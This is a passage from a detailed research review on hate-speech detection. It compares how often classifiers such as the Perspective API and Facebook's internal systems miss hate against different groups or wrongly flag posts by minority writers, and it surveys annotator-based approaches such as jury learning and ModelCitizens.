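The good results for women in this audit do not necessarily contradict the tests with identical sentences, in which several classifiers missed hate against women most often. Pinned AUC measures ranking, while those tests counted mistakes at a fixed threshold. The audit also used different texts for each group, and those about women may have been easier to classify.

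The models also differed. Wang and Song tested prompted language models, while HateCheck's worst result for women came from a BERT classifier trained on tweets. Both HateCheck and this audit tested the Perspective API, whose HateCheck results were no worse for women than for other groups.

Hartmann and colleagues' word-swapping experiment doesn't settle the question, because it compared women with men instead of with other minorities. But in one of their examples, "Being female is fun" scored an average of 0.16 across the five services, while the same sentence scored 0.31 with "Black" and 0.42 with "Muslim". If hateful sentences follow the same pattern, an attack on women is more likely to fall below the threshold than an identical attack on Muslims. One harmless sentence is very weak evidence, but it shows how the services could do well for women on pinned AUC and badly for them in a test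 whose sentences differ only in the group named.

### Real tweets across languages and countries

Tonneau and colleagues also used *HateDay*'s random sample of tweets to compare languages and countries. The best classifier for each language had an average precision of 23.1% across the five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. English scored about 10%, no better than Arabic and well below French (38%) and Spanish (34%).

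Among the four English-speaking countries in the sample, average precision was 43% for India, 31% for Nigeria, 12% for the United States and 9% for Kenya. This ranking is only a rough guide, because average precision tends to be higher where hate is more common, and hate speech made up 1.7% of the Indian tweets but 0.2% of the Kenyan ones. The Kenyan sample also contained just 31 hateful tweets.

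Local training data seem to help. A classifier trained on Nigerian tweets scored 31% on the Nigerian sample, while the Perspective API scored 9%. The Nigerian classifier also had an advantage because its training labels and the test labels followed similar definitions.

The targets of hate also varied by country. Religious hate, mostly against Muslims, made up 41% of all hate in the Indian sample but did not appear in the Kenyan tweets. Hate based on caste appeared only in India. A test that covers only the groups common in American datasets would not show whether a classifier recognises caste-based hate.

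Tonneau and colleagues counted a hateful tweet as missed if its score was outside the top 1%. Hate against political groups made up a larger share of the misses than of all hate in 10 of the 12 samples, but most definitions of hate speech don't protect political groups. Gender-based hate was over-represented among the misses in 7 samples, about what one would expect by chance. Racial hate was under-represented in 8 and religious hate in 10. The classifiers did badly overall on these tweets, but comparatively well on racial and religious hate, which mostly affect minorities.

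Human reviewers can make up for some of this. If they read the highest-scoring 10% of tweets, they would find 70 to 90% of the hateful ones in most samples, but only 40% in the Turkish sample.

Detecting hate speech protects people only if the platform then acts on it. In their follow-up, Tonneau and colleagues checked which tweets had disappeared after five months. About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted 8.6% of them, and either the company or the users had deleted the other 11.8%. With other features of the tweets held constant, hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than neutral ones, whereas scams were 29 percentage points more likely to. Violent hateful tweets were as likely to disappear as other hateful tweets.

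Staffing may add to the differences between languages. Tonneau and colleagues simulated how much exposure to hate Twitter's moderators could prevent if they reviewed the highest-scoring tweets first. With the staff numbers Twitter reported in 2023, moderators could meaningfully reduce exposure in English, French and German but barely reduce it in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

### Facebook's internal research

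The most detailed evidence about a platform's own software comes from internal Facebook documents that The Washington Post obtained. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) described a project called WoW, short for "worst of the worst". *Facebook's race-blind practices around hate speech* (The Washington Post, 2021, republished by the Press Herald) explained the project's findings and what executives had rejected.

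In 2019 Facebook researchers showed 75 examples of hate speech to more than 10,000 users. Of the ten that users rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three attacked women, Mexicans and white people. White conservatives the researchers interviewed in the American South largely agreed about which examples were worst.

Facebook's software mostly removed attacks on white people and men. According to a document from April 2020, expressions of contempt, disgust or claims of inferiority aimed at these two groups made up roughly 90% of the hate speech subject to removal. By contrast, 55% of the content that users reported as most harmful in 2019 attacked Black people, Muslims, LGBTQ people or Jews.

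The 90% figure doesn't show how much anti-Black hate the software missed. If 9,000 posts insult white people or men, 1,000 attack Black people, and the software catches half of each, then 90% of the removals concern white people and men even though the miss rates are equal. The stronger evidence is that, according to the documents, the software consistently failed to remove the most derogatory racist content. During the protests over George Floyd's murder in June 2020, it also removed "white trash" and "cracker" more often than slurs against Black people, Jews and transgender people.

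The researchers blamed several of the company's choices. Its rules treated all races alike, and "men are pigs" counted as much as a racist attack. Mild insults were common, and the software had become good at finding them. The company had also decided against automatically deleting many slurs because the software couldn't distinguish hostile uses from friendly ones within a group. That decision probably prevented false alarms but caused the software to miss more hate.

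In December 2019 the team proposed that the software automatically remove only direct threats against anyone and hate against Black people, Jews, LGBTQ people, Muslims and people of mixed race. Users could still report other posts to human moderators. Executives rejected most of the plan in early 2020 but agreed to stop automatically deleting contempt for white people, men and Americans, which meant about 10,000 fewer deletions a day. This change alone would not have caught more hate against minorities.

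Facebook's spokesman said the full plan would have reduced automatic removals of hate speech, such as claims that women are inferior and contempt for multiracial people. The objection about women is fair, because the plan left them out. The objection about multiracial people is puzzling, because they were among the five groups the plan covered, as Axios' *Facebook sidelined hate speech study* (2021) also reports.

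### Meta's changes since 2025

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, began to rely more on user reports and less on its own searches for hateful content. Meta denies that this change led to more antisemitism on its platforms, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

Moderation that relies on user reports can also miss hateful posts in groups of like-minded people, because the posts may never reach anyone who objects to them. A Daily Maverick article on leaked Facebook documents describes repeat offenders who join such groups, where members rarely report one another. According to an internal Facebook report from August 2020, 99% of a set of American users who repeatedly posted hate speech and also shared misinformation were still active.

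There is limited evidence on what has happened since the change. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had found a fourfold increase in hateful comments on Facebook since 2025. But eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026), apparently about the same research, describes threats and sexual harassment aimed at American politicians. If both articles cover the same research, the increase may not reflect what minorities experience. More hateful comments also don't necessarily mean that Meta is missing a larger share of them.

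Other evidence concerns particular cases. Amnesty International USA (*Hungary*, 2026) accused Meta of failing to act on well-documented risks to LGBTI people. The Oversight Board (*AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*) overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake containing hate speech against refugees. These cases show that Meta left some hate online, but they can't show how often it does so or whether other groups fare better.

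Meta may soon rely more on automated moderation. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* describes job cuts in May 2026 that included platform safety staff, and reports from the following month that the company planned to replace 90% of its content moderation with AI.

### What outsiders cannot measure

Facebook's public figures can't show how much hate against each group it misses. In 2020 the company said its software detected 95% of hate speech proactively, but this was 95% of the comments that the company had identified as hate speech. Suppose users post 10,000 hateful comments and Facebook identifies only 500 of them, 475 through its software and 25 through user reports. The proactive rate would be 95% even though Facebook missed 9,500 of the comments. This example may be realistic, since Tonneau and colleagues cite leaked documents indicating that Facebook removed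 only about 5% of hateful content in 2021.

Dwoskin and colleagues reported that Facebook didn't publish the accuracy of its hate-speech software. Laura Murphy, who led an independent civil rights audit of the company, said Facebook had told her it didn't record which groups hate speech targeted. She later concluded from leaked findings that the company must have collected some of this data.

An outside researcher who finds a hateful post usually can't tell whether the software missed it, a moderator approved it or nobody reviewed it. Measuring how often hate speech against each group is missed would require a random sample of posts, labels for their targets, and the platform's scores and decisions. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large platforms, but Hartmann and colleagues note that this right doesn't cover moderation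 services from separate companies such as Jigsaw.

### The end of the Perspective API

The Perspective API, which closes at the end of December, has been unusually open to outside testing. Jigsaw published some of the API's training data and evaluations. In its closing notice, Jigsaw said that demand for a standalone tool had fallen and that it would not help users move to another service.

In their 2026 review of 241 papers, Hartmann and colleagues classed 83 as using the service as a baseline for other classifiers and 18 as critiques. The other 140 used it as a measuring instrument to study online discussions (50 papers), filter training data for language models (29), or evaluate language models (61).

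The Perspective API's failures to detect hate speech therefore affected much more than comment moderation. A developer who used the API to filter training text would have left in much of the implicit hate. If the developer then used the API to test the finished model, the test would also have missed much of the implicit hate that the model produced.

The service had other weaknesses that could cause it to miss hate speech. It scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so it missed any attack that came later. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts, about 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way. A difference between the miss rates in two papers may therefore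 come from an update that neither paper mentions.

The Perspective API has no obvious replacement. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages, compared with the API's 18. Before the shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues saved the API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare new classifiers with those scores, but they won't be able to change the group named in a sentence and see how the API's score changes.

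## Studies of false alarms on what minority groups write

Researchers have also found the opposite error, in which harmless posts by members of minority groups are flagged in these datasets and by these services. The two errors are easy to confuse because people call both bias against, for example, Black users, but missed hate concerns whom a post attacks and these false alarms concern who wrote it. A platform can make both mistakes in one conversation if it leaves up a racist insult and deletes the target's angry reply. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, point out that missing hate speech leaves the attacker unpunished, while a false alarm may punish the victim.

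### African American English in two Twitter datasets

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied tweets in African American English. The Perspective API gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.95 and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 0.06, although speakers of the dialect consider both harmless.

Twitter accounts don't usually state the user's race, so the researchers inferred each tweet's dialect from its words. They used a statistical model that others had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations. The locations were matched with census data so that the model could learn which words were more common in areas with larger Black, white, Hispanic or Asian populations. It estimates the probability that a tweet is in African American English or in "white-aligned" English. Dialect is only a rough guide to race, since many Black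 people don't write in African American English and some other people do. Among users who had stated their race, the dialect estimate had a correlation of 0.21 with being Black.

Sap and colleagues trained a neural network on each of two widely used datasets, one from 2017 with about 25,000 tweets and one from 2018 with about 100,000. Each figure in the table is the share of test tweets wrongly given a label, out of all those that should have received a different one.

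| Training data | Dialect | Wrongly labelled offensive or abusive | Wrongly labelled hateful | Wrongly labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 dataset | African American English | 46.3% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 2017 dataset | White-aligned English | 9.0% | 3.8% | 7.9% |
| 2018 dataset | African American English | 26.0% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| 2018 dataset | White-aligned English | 4.5% | 0.8% | 30.5% |

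The 46.3% isn't quite a false alarm rate, because the tweets not labelled offensive include hate speech as well as harmless tweets. In the 2017 dataset as a whole, hate speech makes up about a quarter of those not labelled offensive, so some of the 46.3% may be hateful tweets that the classifier put in a milder category. Still, the difference between the dialects is very large.

Misses showed the opposite pattern. The first classifier labelled 7.9% of the offensive and hateful tweets in white-aligned English as harmless, but only 1.1% of those in African American English. (The 30.5% for the second classifier is harder to interpret because it includes spam.) A classifier that gives higher scores to everything in one dialect would produce this pattern. But the low miss rate doesn't mean that the classifier protected Black people well, because the table covers tweets written in African American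 English, not abuse of Black people. If most racist abuse of Black people is in white-aligned English, it is in the dialect where the classifier missed more.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets without abuse labels, assuming that tweets in the two dialects were equally toxic on average. The 2017 classifier gave tweets in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. Among users who had stated their race, the averages were closer, at 20.0% for Black users and 13.5% for white users. For the Perspective API, the correlation between a user being Black and the toxicity score was only 0.04, so a service can badly misjudge particular phrases even when its average scores differ little between groups.

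### Telling annotators the likely dialect

Sap and colleagues then tested whether annotators would judge tweets differently if they knew the likely dialect. They collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its inferred dialect, and the third saw the author's likely race. The table shows how often the workers answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

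| What annotators saw | Could offend anyone | Offensive to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone. Only information about race significantly reduced the annotators' own offence.

The instructions may have caused much of this. They told annotators that certain words are harmless in African American English, and the version about race included examples of Black users' tweets marked as non-toxic. The results also combine harmless and abusive tweets. A lower rating is an improvement for a friendly greeting but a mistake for a threat against a Black woman, and a classifier trained on the new labels might learn to miss such threats.

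### Five datasets compared

Davidson and colleagues used the same dialect model to select users who wrote mostly in one dialect. This gave them 1.1 million "black-aligned" tweets and 14.5 million "white-aligned" ones. They trained a logistic regression classifier on each of five datasets: the two that Sap and colleagues used, Waseem and Hovy's collection of racist and sexist tweets, a smaller set that activists labelled, and a set of tweets labelled for harassment.

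| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy's collection | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Waseem and Hovy's collection | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Activists' labels | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 2017 dataset | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 2017 dataset | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Harassment dataset | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
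| 2018 dataset | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| 2018 dataset | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

Nearly every classifier flagged black-aligned tweets more often than white-aligned ones, including the classifier trained on activists' labels, so using expert annotators did not remove the difference. But the tweets have no abuse labels, so the results can't show how many flags were wrong. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets may contain different amounts of abuse.

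They also compared tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "a", which Black users often use without hostility. It appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. The classifier trained on the 2018 dataset labelled 91% of the black-aligned tweets with this word as hate speech, and 93% of the white-aligned ones. Multiplying these rates by the word's frequency gives about 2.1 percentage points of the 11.1% in the table for black-aligned tweets, and 0.1 points of the 6.1% for white-aligned ones. The word therefore accounts for about 2 points of the 5-point gap, and the other 3 come from other wording or from a real difference in abuse.

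### Drag queens, white nationalists and reclaimed slurs

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, used the Perspective API to compare the toxicity of tweets by American drag queens and white nationalists. Sulmicelli (2023), in *Algorithmic content moderation and the LGBTQ+ community's freedom of expression*, reports that they scored 114,000 tweets. Toxicity ranged from about 17% to 38% for the drag queens' accounts and from 21% to 29% for the white nationalists'. The word "gay" on its own scored 76%.

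Many of the drag queens' insults were friendly. One wrote, "So proud of this bitch. Love seeing you on @AmericanIdol." In *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance*, Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022) explain that mock insults help queer people bond and become less sensitive to real ones. They add that newcomers may mistake the insults for malice and that some members of the community don't take part.

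The comparison shows that toxicity scores are a poor way to tell hostile accounts from friendly ones. It doesn't give a rate for false alarms or missed hate speech, because the scores are for whole accounts and white nationalists also write harmless tweets. Some of their hateful tweets probably scored low because they were polite, which Perspective's definition of toxicity allows.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, built a test by inserting eight slurs into 109 templates made from tweets by non-binary users. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged whether each text would be harmful if its author belonged to the group that the slur insults, and whether it would be harmful if the author did not. On texts that suggested the author belonged to the group, no language model had an F1 above 0.24,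 and asking the models to reason step by step helped little.

A model can have an F1 this low and still classify most texts correctly. If 5 of 100 texts were harmful and a model flagged those 5 and 30 harmless ones, it would classify 70 texts correctly but have an F1 of 0.25. Dorn and colleagues also chose tweets that another classifier, Detoxify, had rated highly toxic, so the test is harder than an ordinary sample. Even so, wrongly flagging 30 of 95 harmless texts would be a serious problem for the people who wrote them.

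### Disagreement within one community

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), 21 annotators labelled posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. Nine labelled 100 posts with the b-word, six labelled 100 with the f-word, and six labelled 100 with the n-word. The researchers recruited them through three organisations for people in AI research, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML. For each post, the annotators said whether they would want moderation software to report it as hate speech if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and whether they would if the author did not.

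The table shows how much the annotators agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and how far the Perspective API's "identity attack" scores were from their answers. The distance is the average difference between a post's score and the share of annotators who would report it. For example, if one of six annotators would report a post that scores 0.75, the difference for that post is 0.58.

| | F-word | B-word | N-word |
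|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, whether the use is derogatory | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Alpha, report if the author is a member | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Alpha, report if the author is an outsider | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Distance from Perspective, author a member | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Distance from Perspective, author an outsider | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Members of the same community agreed only a little more than chance would predict, about as little as Röttger and colleagues' annotators did when giving their personal opinions. The posts were different, but both groups worked without a detailed rule, and belonging to the same community evidently doesn't replace one. The alpha of −0.06 is harder to interpret. If nearly everyone would report nearly every use of the n-word by an outsider, alpha could be close to zero even though people almost always agreed.

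Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest some reasons for the disagreement. One trans person thought that gay men had reclaimed the f-word and that outsiders like themselves should therefore avoid it. The categories "LGBTQ" and "in-group" did not make that distinction. Others had grown up in countries where the words had different histories.

A majority vote among six such annotators would make their community look more united than it is, and six others might produce different labels. But their disagreement doesn't make the classifier right. Perspective gave every post with the n-word a score of at least 0.40, and its scores were much closer to those the annotators wanted for outsiders than to those they wanted for Black authors. Chance and colleagues compared only Perspective with the annotators, so newer models may do better. But GLM's false alarms on reclaimed slurs in Wang and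 Song's test suggest that the problem remains.

These results also show a limit of any classifier that uses only text. If annotators would leave up a sentence by a Black author but report the same sentence by a white author, no single score can be right for both. Software could try to infer the author's race, but Chance and colleagues oppose this because it would support surveillance.

### How one weakness causes both errors

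A classifier that relies on slurs and group names can flag harmless posts and miss hateful ones for the same reason. In the earlier example of a word-based classifier, a slur alone raised the score to σ(−3 + 5) = 0.88, so a friendly greeting with a reclaimed slur would be classified as hateful. The remark about lowering standards to hire women scored only 0.12 and was missed. No threshold can classify both posts correctly, because the harmless one has the higher score.

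*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared the Perspective API's scores with people's ratings. The "profanity" category made up 82% of the comments that the service scored as toxic but people did not. Identity attacks were the largest category, at 39%, among comments that people found toxic but the service scored low.

A group's ordinary name can also raise a classifier's toxicity score more than a slur does. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) put slurs and ordinary group names into hateful sentences from HateCheck. On average, the Perspective API gave the versions with slurs lower toxicity scores, especially when the slurs were antisemitic, although the n-word almost always scored higher than "Black". A service that gives high scores to a group's ordinary name is likely to flag harmless posts by members of that group and miss attacks that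 use a slur it doesn't recognise. In the study by Chance and colleagues, a post that told someone to shut up and called them a form of the f-word scored at most 0.21.

The labels in the 2017 dataset may have contributed to both errors. Davidson and colleagues' classifier labelled about 99% of tweets with the b-word as offensive and less than 2% as hate speech, in both dialects. A platform that removed everything labelled offensive would delete friendly uses of the word, while one that removed only hate speech would leave up nearly all the misogynist uses. The classifier that missed at least 55% of hateful sentences about women in the HateCheck tests was trained on the same dataset.

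Waseem and Hovy's collection has a different gap, in that it rarely includes the n-word in either spelling. A classifier trained on it therefore has little chance to learn about anti-Black racism. The effect was still similar, as the classifier labelled black-aligned tweets as sexist more often than white-aligned ones.

### What a lower threshold costs

If a classifier misses too much hate against one group, a platform can lower the threshold for posts that mention that group. But this also flags any harmless posts about the group that score between the two thresholds. Many of these false alarms will be on posts by members of the group, who have more reason than most people to mention it.

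Suppose that 200 hateful and 1,000 harmless posts mention a group, and that the scores of each kind follow a bell curve of the same width. Let the harmless posts have an average of 0 and the hateful ones an average of d, in standard deviations. At a threshold t,

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t), and false negative rate = Φ(t − d),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

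| | AUC | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier (d = 2, t = 1.5) | 0.92 | 62 | 67 |
| Same classifier, lower threshold (d = 2, t = 1) | 0.92 | 32 | 159 |
| Better ranking, higher threshold (d = 3, t = 2) | 0.98 | 32 | 23 |

Lowering the threshold catches 30 more hateful posts and wrongly flags 92 more harmless ones. If members of the group wrote 600 of the 1,000 harmless posts and the classifier treats all authors alike, about 55 of those extra false alarms are on their posts. The better classifier's scores separate hateful posts from harmless ones more clearly, so it catches the same 30 posts while reducing false alarms from 67 to 23.

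A lower threshold is easiest to justify when a classifier gives unusually low scores to all posts about a group, because it flags few of the harmless ones to begin with. With Gemma 3 27B, that could apply to posts about Christians, but not to posts about LGBTQ people, where a lower threshold would mostly add false alarms.

Better ranking requires training data from which the classifier can learn what separates hateful posts from harmless ones. Dixon and colleagues' harmless examples, for instance, made both error rates more even across identity terms. The classifier also needs examples of insinuation for topics like "we should hire more women", and examples of friendly use for reclaimed slurs. But when whether a post is hateful depends on the author's identity, better training on text can't remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed hate speech.

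### Putting protection or speech first

People who put protection first argue that missed hate can drive its targets out of a discussion. Sulmicelli argues that it lets abusers go unpunished and may frighten the people they attack into silence, so leaving hate up also restricts speech. A platform can restore a post it deleted by mistake, but it can't undo a threat that someone has already read. On this view, some false alarms are acceptable, particularly if users can appeal quickly.

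The argument for putting speech first is that false alarms often silence the people the rules are meant to protect. Dorn and colleagues point out that online communities can be vital for transgender and non-binary people who have little support where they live. One of the people Chance and colleagues interviewed said Facebook had removed their Marketplace account because their profile contained the word "trans". Users who expect such removals may avoid certain subjects or disguise ordinary words. Sulmicelli also warns that the threat of legal penalties can lead platforms to delete anything doubtful.

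Neither argument justifies using the same threshold for every decision. Automatic deletion needs a high threshold, because hate is so rare on real platforms that most flags could otherwise be wrong. A lower one makes more sense for sending posts to human reviewers, since a false alarm then takes only a few seconds of a reviewer's time and the post can stay up. That only works if the reviewers can recognise a reclaimed slur or a mock insult, and the annotators who labelled these datasets often had only the text to judge from.

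## Trials of classifiers built on targeted groups' judgements

Reviewers who know a community's language well are hard to recruit, so several research teams have tried to build their judgement into the classifier. Some trained models to predict how particular annotators would label a post. Others retrained a classifier on labels from the targeted group, or told a language model to answer as a member of that group. These systems usually matched people's labels better than ordinary classifiers did, but they didn't always miss less hate speech, and in one trial the classifier missed more.

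### Predicting each annotator separately

A majority vote can discard the label of the one annotator who recognised an attack, as the calculation with panels of five showed. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained on every annotator's labels and took the majority vote over the predictions instead. They used the Gab dataset, which 18 research assistants had labelled, with about three labels per post.

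In their main model, BERT converts a post into a list of 768 numbers. Each of 18 small classifiers then uses those numbers to predict one annotator's label. During training, only predictions for annotators who labelled a post count towards the model's error on it. But every error adjusts the shared BERT network, so predictions for an annotator with few labels also benefit from the other annotators' labels. For a new post, the model predicts all 18 labels and uses the majority label.

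| Model | Missed hate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier trained on majority labels | 31.2% | 49.5% | 57.3 |
| Shared network, one small classifier per annotator | 40.0% | 59.0% | 59.5 |
| A separate BERT model for each annotator | 53.9% | 64.0% | 53.5 |

The shared network's F1 was two points higher than the ordinary classifier's because it raised fewer false alarms, but it also missed more hate. Judging by the percentages that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues give, the ordinary classifier caught about 434 hateful posts that the shared network missed, while the reverse was true of only about 147. One post that only the shared network missed was "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" All the annotators who saw it had called it hateful, but only 8 of the network's 18 predicted labels were "hateful".

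The test also used majority labels, so an attack that only one annotator recognised still counted as harmless. The research assistants were not recruited as members of the groups under attack. The trial therefore can't show whether the method recovers hate that a targeted group would recognise.

The separate predictions are still useful for finding likely misses. The researchers measured uncertainty by multiplying the share of predicted "hateful" labels by the share of "harmless" ones, which gives 0 for a unanimous vote and 0.25 for an even split. Uncertainty averaged 0.040 when the model correctly called a post harmless and 0.141 when it missed hate, so a moderator could send posts with close votes to human reviewers.

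Requiring fewer votes would also catch some of the missed posts. The Nazi post had 44% of the predicted votes, so a 40% threshold would catch it. "They should force the 'refugees' to wear this crap" had only 33%. A threshold low enough to catch that post would also flag "Are the democrats guilty of treason?", which had 39% and which most annotators considered harmless.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators who tend to agree and models each cluster instead of each person. This did better than majority-vote training, and better than modelling every annotator, which needs more predictors. But the clusters, like the groups Akhtar and colleagues formed, may not match any social group.

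### Letting a platform choose the jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let a platform decide whose predicted judgements count. They used 107,620 social media comments from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. Five people from a pool of 17,280 had rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The system works in four steps:

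1. A moderator fills twelve jury seats by describing the jurors, for example four Black women and eight people of any background. The mix can change with the topic of the post.
2. A model predicts how each annotator in the pool would rate the comment. It uses the text, the annotator's groups, and a set of numbers learned from that annotator's own past ratings.
3. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages.
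4. If the result is at least 1 ("slightly toxic"), the comment counts as toxic.

Averaging gives a small group more influence than a majority vote would. Suppose the model predicts a rating of 2.2 from each member of the targeted group and 0.4 from everyone else. With one member on a jury of 12, the average is 0.55 and the comment stays up. With four members, the average is 1.0, enough to count as toxic, although the other eight jurors would have won a vote.

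The predictions were closer to individual people's ratings than those of an ordinary classifier, which gives the same answer for everyone. The average error was 0.61 points, down from 0.90. Among Black annotators, for whom the ordinary classifier had the largest error of any racial group reported, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

Most of the gain came from information about individual annotators rather than their groups. A version of the model given annotators' groups but not their past ratings had an error of 0.81, so group membership accounts for less than a third of the improvement. This fits the surveys of annotators, in which demographics were weak predictors.

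Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The share of non-white jurors in these designs was 2.9 times the share in the original annotator pool. On average, a moderator's jury reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that people disagreed about more than usual. The researchers don't say how many reversals went from harmless to toxic, so it's unclear whether the juries would have missed less abuse. The error figures don't show this either, because they count ratings that are too high and ratings that are too low in the same way.

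A jury also needs enough real people to draw from. The test data included only 54 Hispanic conservative men, for example, and the system does not fill seats from a group that is too small. It also does not stop a moderator from choosing a hostile jury, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier.

### Predicting the ratings of the group under attack

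Choosing a suitable jury requires knowing whom a post attacks, which a moderator may not recognise. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, automated this step, using the same ratings as *Jury Learning*. They trained GPT-2 on the Social Bias Inference Corpus to name the group a comment targets, and their software then looks for annotators who belong to that group. A second model, based on RoBERTa, predicts the rating each of those annotators would give, using the comment and a short description of the annotator's demographics and survey answers, such as whether they consider toxic comments a problem.

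The error in predicting the targeted group's average rating fell from 0.76 points, for a model given only the text, to 0.59. On comments that members of the group had found at least somewhat offensive, it fell from 0.96 to 0.80. The second result is closer to a test of missed hate, because a classifier that rated such a comment far too low would miss it. But the error also includes predictions that were too high, and 0.80 is a large error on a scale from 0 to 4.

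The system often misidentified the groups that comments targeted. In a check of 100 comments, it identified exactly the right groups in 58 and was at least partly right in 81. When it identifies the wrong group, it predicts the wrong people's ratings. It probably has the most trouble with coded attacks, which don't name their target.

Single facts about annotators did little to improve the predictions. The error for individual ratings was 0.88 with the text alone, and adding race did not change it. Adding only gender raised it to 1.0. Combining all the demographic details reduced it to 0.79, and adding the survey answers reduced it to 0.69. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using the predictions to find comments on which the targeted group may disagree with the majority, then sending those comments to human moderators. They warn that the method does not replace recruiting enough annotators from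 minority groups.

### How members and outsiders labelled the same posts

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these trials with labels from the targeted groups themselves. They recruited 828 annotators in the United States to label posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, LGBTQ+ people, and women. Each post had six ratings, three from members of the group it was about and three from outsiders, for about 40,000 ratings in total. The annotators rated how toxic the post would be to that group on a scale from 1 to 5, and anything above 3 counted as toxic.

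The dataset has 6,822 posts but only 2,520 different statements, all from ToxiGen and therefore written by GPT-3. The other 4,302 posts repeat those statements inside short Reddit-style conversations, some hostile and some harmless, written by GPT-4o.

Members of the targeted groups and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Suvarna and colleagues call it "missed harm" when only members considered a post toxic, and "amplified harm" when only outsiders did. Amplified harm was more common overall, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jews, but also in posts about Black people. Missed harm was more common in posts about Asian people. The two were more balanced in posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

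Chance could explain much of the 27.5%, because each panel had only three annotators and they agreed only modestly, with alphas from 0.30 to 0.47. In a simple statistical model with that much agreement and 40% of labels toxic, two panels of three from the same population would differ on roughly 18 to 26% of posts. Suvarna and colleagues don't report a comparison between two panels of members. Still, chance alone would not make disagreements lean one way for women and the other way for Asian people, and members' and outsiders' ratings did differ significantly.

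For several groups in *ModelCitizens*, replacing outsiders' labels with group members' labels would correct more false alarms than misses, because more posts would change from toxic to harmless than the reverse. Some posts about every group would still change from harmless to toxic, which would help classifiers catch abuse that outsiders had overlooked. Goyal and colleagues, by contrast, had found that LGBTQ raters were slightly more likely than outsiders to call comments toxic.

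The wording of the question may have contributed, because outsiders had to judge how harmful a post would be to somebody else, and a cautious person might guess high. The synthetic posts may matter too. GPT-3 wrote them from a few dozen examples per group, so they probably contain fewer of the codes that real users invent and that group members learn to recognise from experience. A test on real posts might find more harm that only members notice. Even with the synthetic posts, adding a conversation increased missed harm for most groups.

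### Retraining on members' labels

Suvarna and colleagues held back 669 posts for testing, treated the members' labels as correct, and trained two language models on the rest. Training raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 64.3% to 75.2%, 5.5 percentage points above OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the models they had not retrained. Three moderation tools (the Perspective API, OpenAI's Moderation API and Llama Guard 3) averaged 63.6%. That is only slightly better than calling every post harmless, which would have scored about 60% because about 40% of the posts were toxic.

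The published accuracy and F1 scores are enough to estimate misses and false alarms separately. If a model makes E mistakes in total, then

toxic posts caught = F1 × E / (2 × (1 − F1))

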